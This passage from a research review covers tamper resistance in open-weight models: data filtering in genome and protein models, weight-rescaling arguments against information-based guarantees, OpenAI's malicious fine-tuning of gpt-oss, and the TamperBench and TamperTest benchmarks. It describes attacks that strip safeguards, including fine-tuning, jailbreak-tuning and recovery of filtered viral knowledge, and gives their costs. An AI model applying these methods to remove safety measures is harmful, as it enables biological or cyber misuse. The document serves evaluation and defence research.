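*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests, and used it to check how well this filter holds up. One of its measures is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter. A model that finds all four DNA letters equally likely has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the right letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

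Researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on a genus of human viruses, leaving out one species, and measured perplexity on that species. Within 50 steps, perplexity fell to the level of harmless DNA of a kind that Evo 2 had seen in training. This took 0.72 hours on one H100 processor, and the result was the same for a second genus.

Recovery was much harder across a larger evolutionary distance. When the team left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20% for papillomaviruses, but it was still above the level for harmless DNA. For herpesviruses, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Species in the same genus often have very similar genomes, so the 50-step result mainly shows that a model can quickly learn about one virus from its close relatives. An attacker therefore needs data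 on only some of the species in a genus.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses, by correlating its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 processor-hours, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164. Without fine-tuning, a linear model trained on Evo 2's activations performed about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 already contained dangerous knowledge. But they fitted the linear model to thousands of measured mutations, so it may have combined general features of proteins with what it learned from those measurements.

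The predictions were still poor after these attacks. In a blog post about the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson put the correlation at about 0.2, which they call far too low for reliable misuse.

Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests can't show how much capability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models, with and without filtering, at five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used open model that predicts hidden parts of a protein from the rest. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the data.

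Filtering became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196. For a model trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Maiwald and colleagues report that two other teams found the same trend in language models of up to five billion parameters.

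Fine-tuning on the removed proteins nevertheless restored the lost performance at every model size. The table shows how much computation this took for predicting viral proteins, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The costs for the two smaller models are based on the price that Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest.

| Parameters | Computation to match the unfiltered model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
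| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Larger models need more fine-tuning to recover the filtered knowledge because filtering leaves a wider gap in what they know. They learn more from each fine-tuning step, but not enough to make up for the wider gap. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

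### Why the results differ from those for language models

Filtering looks much less effective in the biological results than in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the attacks were longer. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest protein model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, about three to four times as many as were used in the 10,000-step attack on the language models. The units aren't equivalent, because a token in a protein model is a single amino acid. Still, a longer attack might have restored the language models' knowledge too.

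Access to data is a more fundamental difference. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences labelled by species, so an attacker can find what the filter removed without understanding it. Dangerous knowledge in ordinary language is scattered through papers, lectures and web pages, and an attacker has to judge which sources are relevant and correct. Because viral sequences are easy to find, Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates, and they warn that this may not be justified for other kinds of model.

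The tests also measure different abilities. Genome models are trained to predict the next letter of a genome, so more training on similar genomes directly improves that ability. A language model has to use what it reads in a paper to answer a question in a different form. Filtered language models may also become relatively easier to restore as they get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger GPT-2 models needed a smaller fraction of their original training data to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral proteins.

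### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

The case for filtering is that relearning something from scratch takes longer than removing a refusal. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked whether this can be guaranteed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise and SpecDef.

Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, which is zero if knowing one thing doesn't help in guessing another. After perfect filtering, the weights have zero mutual information with the removed documents, provided those documents were drawn independently of the rest. They ask whether this implies a minimum number of fine-tuning steps before the model recovers the removed knowledge.

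A model with two weights shows why it doesn't. Suppose the model computes a·b·x, where x is 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal x. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. The same is true if a = 0 and b = 0.
2. The gradient for a is (ab − 1)b, and the gradient for b is (ab − 1)a. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, these are −1 and 0, so one step at a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1 and b = 1. The model now gets every answer right.
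3. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes anything.
4. A guarantee based only on information must promise the same minimum for both models. It can't promise more than one step, because one step is enough for the model with b = 1.

Rosati and colleagues show that filtering can produce a model that an attacker can train to be harmful in one step. In their example, training on safe data never changes the weight that the attacker needs to change, so the weights contain no information about the harmful examples. But the model already has a suitable input feature, and the attacker only needs to connect it to the output. In a language model, ordinary biology could similarly provide concepts that make the filtered-out facts easy to learn.

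An attacker can also change how fast a model learns without changing what it computes. In the same two-weight model, a = 1 and b = 1 gives the same output and holds the same information as a = 10 and b = 0.1. For a small step, the change in output is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the second version initially changes about 50 times as fast at the same learning rate. A guarantee must therefore hold for the fastest version an attacker can easily reach. SpecDef also changes the weights without changing the output, but does so to make fine-tuning unstable.

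The order of training matters too. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0 and trains once on a harmful example whose label is 1 or −1, with a learning rate of 0.5. The weight becomes 0.5 or −0.5. Three steps on safe examples with label 0 then shrink it to 0.0625 or −0.0625. The weight's sign still matches the harmful label, so no information has been lost. But the weight is now further from that label, so the model will take more steps to relearn it. The speed of recovery therefore doesn't show whether a model has kept all of the harmful information or lost all of it.

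### The experiment on the filtered models

To test the argument on a real defence, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one from *Deep Ignorance*. Before training, they rescaled some weights in ways that cancel out, leaving each model's outputs unchanged. This rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to train and the filtered one faster. All the models then trained for 293 steps on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, with another 100 held back for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the number of steps, which is a median.

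| | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to be faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent advantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although its outputs before the attack had not changed. The paper's introduction concludes that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is just an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may do little or nothing to prevent tampering. The discussion is more cautious. It presents the result as a limit on guarantees and says filtering may still be useful.

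The evidence fits the cautious version better. Accuracy on the training questions mostly measures how fast a model memorises the answers the attacker gives it. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one, though 100 questions are too few to tell whether that gap is real. Rosati and colleagues also didn't rescale the unfiltered model to make it faster, although by their own reasoning a fair comparison needs the fastest version of each model.

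Another problem is that the experiment used the full WMDP set, including questions that models can guess from the answer options. Language models shown only the options scored 50% to 55% on that set. A filtered model could therefore reach 54% by learning how correct options tend to look, without learning much biology. The attack is also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it trains the model on questions instead of papers.

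A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that rescaling speeds up recovery. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to classify news articles, then removed its ability to distinguish two of the categories. Fine-tuning restored the ability in 280 steps without rescaling and in 25 steps with it. They tried three learning rates for each version and kept the fastest result. The highest rate was fastest in both cases, so an even higher one might have narrowed the difference. They also used only one random seed.

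The objection is strongest against claims that a defence withstands a given number of fine-tuning steps. If a change to the weights that needs little compute can make fine-tuning several times faster, resistance to 10,000 steps of one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another attack of the same length. The objection may also apply to the 20-fold improvement that Glarou and Jaggi report. Part of that improvement could arise because gradient ascent leaves the weights in a state from which ordinary training is slow, and an attacker might find a way around that.

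But the argument is about the number of training steps, assuming the attacker already has the data. Even in the two-weight model, the attacker has examples with the right answers. Rescaling can help a model learn a fact from a document faster, but it can't supply a fact that isn't in the weights and can't be deduced from them. Filtering can therefore still force an attacker to find accurate documents. How hard that is depends on the subject, and for viral sequences it is not very hard.

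### Knowledge and general skills

Filtering has worked less well against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. In 2025, Maini and colleagues built a group of small language models called SafeLM, using several safety methods during pretraining, including filtering out toxic and other harmful text. They found that the filtering sometimes made the finished models easier to attack through prompts, and suggested that a model may need to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

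*Deep Ignorance* tested two of these models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breakers protected both models better. Other researchers also got past SafeLM's safeguards without training the model.

The team explains the contrast with their biology results using the same distinction Casper and colleagues draw between knowledge and general tendencies. A specific fact about a pathogen appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, whereas a model can learn to comply with requests from almost any conversation. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, and the SafeLM models are too small to show how larger ones would behave.

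General skills raise a similar difficulty, because a model can learn them from permitted material, and the protein models give some evidence of this. In the two largest, filtering weakened predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect the stability of its proteins. Maiwald and colleagues think that some kinds of prediction transfer better from non-viral proteins. They also fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored 0.091 higher, so the filter still had an effect.

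Dangerous knowledge is likely to be harder to filter out in offensive computer security than in biology. A filter can remove descriptions of particular attacks, but finding a flaw in a program uses the same understanding of code that developers want a model to have so it can fix one.

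## gpt-oss and the testing of models before their weights are released

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking, then compared it with existing models. OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to publish the weights.

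Other developers had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that such tests cover only the version the developer releases.

### A well-funded attacker

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The policy also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

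The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Most attacks in research on defences cost far less, often tens of dollars.

The team simulated this attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The team also trained one version to be good at biology and another at cybersecurity.

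### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web more effectively, because its earlier models had scored much better on biological risk tests when they had web access. It also used specialist training data, including new examples for the model's weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have.

The table compares the result with human experts on four tests, using scores from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

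| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
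| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The released model scores about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refuses to answer. Without the refusals, the model exceeds the expert score, so testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. But the paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives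 that gap as 1.2 points, and differences this small could easily be noise.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included longer tasks and manual testing, the model fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

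The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, but about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and only slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. The other open-weight models had received no malicious fine-tuning or comparable tools, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. When the released gpt-oss had no web access, another open-weight model performed at or near its level on most of the tests.

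### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to find a hidden string. They tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not trained on and in five emulated networks where an attack takes a chain of steps.

The training had little effect. The model's score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and in the model card it was three points below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of the networks unaided. The paper reports successes only when models received hints, while the model card reports none even with hints.

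Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web access also helped little. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

The team also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successes and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additions raised the score by more than four points. The team estimates by extrapolation that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

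### The case for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

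The comparison with other open models depends on when the developer makes it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and their results strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little. Any developer can argue this way, so small increases can add up to a large one. Ten successive releases that each scored two points above the best existing model would raise the level by 20 points, though no single release would look significant. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

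### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had one hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

Several of the changes strengthened the tests. OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and created a test from material the model could not have seen. It also updated an old virology test, tried stronger software around the model in the cybersecurity tests, and reported refusals separately from other failures. Other changes clarified the paper's assumptions about costs and attackers with few resources.

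OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to generate several answers on every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done part of this and expected little further gain.

Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. The model's weakness at finding protocol errors was one of the main reasons for placing it below High, but the model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so dropping ProtocolQA might not have changed the conclusion.

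The reviewers also asked how much an attacker could gain by using an open model for the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refuse the questions in these tests, apart from Gryphon Free Response, so measuring this would reveal little. That is a fair answer for these tests, but it also shows their limits, because most of them use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and an open model may be most useful to an attacker where a closed one would refuse.

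### What such a test can and cannot show

Malicious fine-tuning gives an estimate of what a capable attacker could get from the weights at the time of release. This partly addresses a problem described in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026): a pre-release evaluation covers one version of a model, but people can then make and share versions that would have failed it. OpenAI made and tested two such versions itself, but other people could make many more.

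The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high. Wallace and colleagues had limited data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and used simple tools. They also didn't retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data, though the filtering had no clear effect on its biology scores. A team with better data or a better method could get more capability out of the same weights.

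Attackers' methods, data and tools will also improve after the release, while the published test stays the same. The cybersecurity result looks particularly likely to become outdated. The model failed mostly because it managed long tasks badly, and other researchers have already improved results by adding software that tracks a task and divides it among several agents.

The test is less informative about attackers with little money. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access. This suggests that someone with a much smaller budget could get a good part of the benefit, though Wallace and colleagues did not measure how much.

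Finally, the method doesn't make a model safer, so it can justify a release only while the fine-tuned model remains too weak to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They say developers will then probably need new approaches, and cite TAR, self-destructing models and better protection for society against biological and cyber threats as examples. Later tests found weaknesses in defences like TAR, which is a problem for this approach too.

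### What other developers have published

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded families of open models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with published tests of tampering. To the team's knowledge, no other developer of a frontier open-weight model had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The researchers caution that other developers may have taken precautions without describing them.

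A later review suggests that practice had changed little by the following spring. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research institute RAND, examined 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It proposes four approaches to evaluation suited to the risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they aren't fully independent.

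Neither review covers the models released since then, so the statement about gpt-oss may no longer hold. The Chinese company Z.AI released one later model, GLM-5.3, in stages in August 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own service and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI had reported less about GLM-4.5, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of the safeguards they looked for in that model's documentation. But Z.AI helped to write the framework, and the account of the release has no information on whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for harm before the weights came out.

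Testing only the released version is a poor guide to a model's risks if its safeguards are easy to remove. In an interview on RAND's website, the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra discussed her team's recent study of several open-weight models and said that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She gave no price and didn't name the models, so her statement can't be compared directly with the cost estimates in other studies. She also stressed that getting information from a model is only a small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker would still have to obtain materials and make, test and release the agent.

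### What the 2026 guidance asks developers to test

Two international documents from 2026 recommend tests like OpenAI's. The Singapore Consensus, which Tse and colleagues cite in support of their own proposals, sets priorities for safety research rather than rules for developers. For open-weight models, it calls for tests of the worst possible misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, and of whether an attacker can easily retrain a model to recover dangerous knowledge that its developer removed.

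The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026 by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, is more detailed. Before release, it asks developers to:

- simulate attacks that change the weights or activations, to find the greatest capability an attacker could reach in high-risk fields;
- give auditors full access to the weights and internal states;
- check whether safeguards survive a wide range of changes, including fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights), quantisation (storing weights less precisely) and merging with other models;
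- compare the model with existing tools and closed models, to estimate how much risk the release adds;
- repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the training, the design, the tools or the form of release.

OpenAI's test covers the first and fourth of these well. It doesn't cover the third, because the team assumed the safeguards would fail and measured only what the model could then do.

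For an open-weight model, simulated tampering gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract in the worst case, because an attacker who can also fine-tune may find a better method than the testers did. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it gives a tighter upper bound. A test by skilled people may still show roughly the most that less skilled attackers could achieve with the same tools, and Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

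Under the framework, an open-weight model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the same High threshold as its closed models, though it gave more weight than usual to how much the release would add to existing risks. The framework permits full release of the weights only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that others might maliciously fine-tune. Models with a higher but tolerable risk should get a staged or restricted release, and the developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. If a model is found to cross a red line after its weights are public, the framework leaves the response to the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host copies and the companies that build on the model.

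## TamperBench, which runs the same attacks against many defences

A developer can't choose between these defences by comparing their papers, because each team attacked its own models with its own data, settings and measure of harm. TamperBench is a public collection of attacks, defences and tests meant to make the results comparable. Hossain and colleagues released it in February 2026, with a revised version for the KDD conference later that year. They used it to attack 21 models in nine ways.

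Sixteen of the models are ordinary Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models with up to eight billion parameters. The other five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams released. These five models use ReFAT, circuit breakers, contrastive learning (CRL), TAR and latent adversarial training (LAT).

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model:

- Two train it on harmful questions and answers, either changing all the weights or using LoRA.
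- One uses the same data translated into French, to see whether damage done in one language carries over to others.
- Three use "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a jailbreak to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply when it sees that jailbreak.
- Two train it on harmless text from books, to represent users who weaken the safeguards by accident.

The ninth attack leaves the weights alone and perturbs the embeddings.

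### A search for the worst usable result

TamperBench trained 40 tampered versions of each model with each fine-tuning attack, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024). A search program chose new settings based on the results so far. With 21 models and eight attacks, this came to 6,720 training runs. TamperBench discarded every version whose MMLU-Pro score was more than 10% below the original model's. For each model and attack, it then reported the remaining version with the highest StrongREJECT score.

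The search matters because a defence can look strong at one setting and fail at another, as RepNoise did at different learning rates. Using the same settings for every model would also be unfair, since those settings might exploit one defence's weaknesses but not another's.

Without the utility limit, a search for the most harmful model often selects one that has lost much of its general ability. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% without the limit, which requires a score of at least 53%. In the first version of the paper, the ReFAT model's score also fell, from 40% to 0%, when the search had no limit.

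The first version of the paper measured utility on only 140 MMLU-Pro questions, which makes the limit imprecise. A score of 45% on that many questions has a standard error of about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point fall that the limit allows. Some attacks may therefore have passed or failed by chance.

MMLU-Pro may also not measure the skills a particular attacker wants. Hossain and colleagues compared it with other tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fell too. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, did not rise or fall with MMLU-Pro scores. An attack that fails the utility limit could therefore leave a model as useful for biology as before.

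### The released defences

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the utility limit. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack.

ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL and LAT made little difference to how often the attacked model refused. After the malicious attacks, models with these defences refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This doesn't contradict the original papers' claims, because the defences were built mainly to withstand attacks on prompts, embeddings or activations. But the protection reported in those papers gives little reason to expect protection against fine-tuning.

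TAR, the only one of the five that simulates fine-tuning, did better. The attacked TAR model refused 38% of requests on average, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score was 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because 22% of the TAR model's replies didn't name one of the lettered options as instructed. Most of the gap remained when a language model marked the replies by their content instead, which raised the score to 24%.

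TAR's low utility also makes its harmfulness score harder to interpret. The utility limit is relative to each model's starting point, so an attack on the TAR model only had to preserve a score of about 16%, when guessing yields around 10%. A tampered TAR model may give confident, detailed answers that contain too little correct information to be much help.

TAR looks much stronger on its average over the malicious attacks than on its worst case. When scored by a second automatic judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The average roughly indicates how many attacks a person might have to try before one works, but the worst case better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve.

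This difference also affected the paper's conclusion about CRL. In an abstract for ICLR 2026, Hossain and colleagues called CRL "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense" (under the name Triplet, after its loss). In the first version of the paper, CRL lowered the average score after malicious attacks by 0.25, but the worst-case score by only 0.01. The revised abstract no longer singles out CRL and concludes that current defences largely fail against a search over attack settings. In the revised version, CRL's average under the second judge was 0.70, which is 0.06 below the undefended model's.

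Stronger attacks are a likely reason for the change, although the two averages for CRL come from different judges. The first version used 64 harmful examples for fine-tuning with LoRA, and its jailbreak-tuning data were only 2% harmful, as if the attacker had to get them past a company's filter, which someone with the weights doesn't have to do. The revised version used 1,350 harmful examples for each malicious attack.

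### Differences between undefended models

The ordinary models' scores also differed, sometimes because of the quality of their answers rather than their safeguards. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, although both rarely refused (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing, which also lowers the score.

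The training that turns a base model into a chat model, which includes safety training, was associated with less harmful behaviour after tampering in one of the two main model families, Qwen3, but with more in the other, Llama 3. The 8B chat and base versions of Llama 3 refused equally often after the attacks, but the chat version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Training a model to follow instructions well can apparently also make it better at following harmful ones once its refusals are gone.

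### Seven defences retrained

When a defence fails on a released model, the cause may be the method or the particular model its developers trained. The team therefore ran a second experiment, retraining seven defences on three models with its own code. Four of the seven have already come up in this report: Booster, CRL, TAR and SDD.

At each update, Booster (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights from w to w′. It then minimises f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)], where f is the prediction error on safe answers and h is the error on harmful ones, so that a step of harmful training reduces h as little as possible.

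Huang and colleagues report that average harmfulness scores with Booster were up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.08% lower than with RepNoise. They designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. In that setting, an attacker can add harmful examples to the data, but the company controls the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls both the data and the training.

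The table describes the seven defences and the checks that Hossain and colleagues made on their own versions of them before the experiment. Scores between 0 and 1 are StrongREJECT scores.

| Defence | What the developer does | Check of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces what one harmful step can teach the model | Llama-2 7B scored 0.03 after a LoRA attack, compared with 0.18 undefended |
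| CRL | Groups the activations of harmful texts together | GCG succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 15% |
| CTRL | Rewrites the training texts so that the model finds them more predictable | Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.37 after a LoRA attack, compared with 0.58 |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals only into neurons that respond to harmful requests and matter little for other tasks | No benefit found, with either the new code or the original |
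| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text | Resisted an attack with 10 examples; attacks with 50 and 100 lowered its MMLU-Pro score |
| T-Vaccine | Trains selected layers to refuse while the activations are perturbed | After fine-tuning on data that were 10% harmful, 7% of Llama-2 7B's answers were harmful; the original paper reported 15% |
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | Llama-3 8B averaged 0.72 over five attacks, compared with 0.76 |

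Most of the checks reproduced at least some benefit, so coding errors are unlikely to explain all the later failures. But the checks were mild. An undefended Llama-2 scored only 0.18 after the attack used to check Booster, far below the scores in the full search.

These defences also largely failed under the search. Even before any attack, CTRL and T-Vaccine each cut Llama-3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 8%, no better than guessing. The T-Vaccine model often copied out one of the worked examples in the prompt, and refused too many questions when the prompt had none. T-Vaccine's developers had measured ability only after fine-tuning the model for a harmless task, so they could have missed these problems.

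The damage from CTRL seems to come from its training data, because Llama-3 lost at least as much ability when the team trained it on the same mixture of datasets without the rewriting. CTRL might do better with other data or settings.

### Tuning the defence instead of the attack

In the first two experiments, the attacker could search for good settings while most of the defences used their defaults. A third experiment let the defender search instead. The team weakened the fine-tuning attack, found the attack settings that worked best against the undefended model, and kept them fixed. They then tried 30 combinations of settings for each of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, to find the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score after the attack.

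In the best result, the weakened attack raised the undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56 but the version with Booster only to 0.07. Tuning can therefore make a defence much more effective than it is at its default settings, and a developer who plans to use one should expect to tune it for each model.

However, none of the tuned defences held against the attack at full strength. This may be because both simulate only one step of fine-tuning, whereas the original TAR simulates 64. A defence can make an attacker's first step useless but have little effect on the hundredth. The tuned settings may also be overfitted to the one attack used to choose them, much as R2D2 protected against GCG but not TAP.

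The defender also had the advantage of seeing the attack first, but when weights are open, the attacker moves second. The search for defence settings optimised only for a low harmfulness score, which a model can achieve by losing its capabilities. A developer using this procedure would therefore need to add a utility limit for the defence too.

### How far the results reach

TamperBench tests defences that make a model refuse. It has no models with filtered training data and doesn't test whether an attacker can recover unlearned knowledge, so its scores don't directly measure how well data filtering or unlearning works. The main results cover models of up to eight billion parameters, and the results for models of 32 and 70 billion are preliminary. All five released defences protect the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

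The collection of attacks has gaps that favour the defences. It doesn't include removing the refusal direction from the weights, which Kuo and colleagues found effective against SEAM and, less consistently, TAR. TamperBench ran the embedding attack with one fixed configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Not searching for a stronger configuration may partly explain the attack's mild results on the larger models.

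More data could also make the fine-tuning attacks stronger. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, the best score for a LoRA attack rose from about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples to about 0.70 with 3,000. Two other optimisers made no difference. TamperBench's worst-case scores are therefore the worst that this search found, and an attacker with more data or a better method might do more damage.

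### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

TamperBench reports the state of a model at the end of an attack, while *TamperTest* (2026) measures it throughout. TamperTest fine-tunes all of a model's weights for 500 steps on one of four datasets, mostly about biology. It tests the model before the attack and after every 100 steps, each time using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

Safety here is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). Multiplying the two gives the tamper resistance score at step t:

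TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this score over the whole attack. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the 500 steps.

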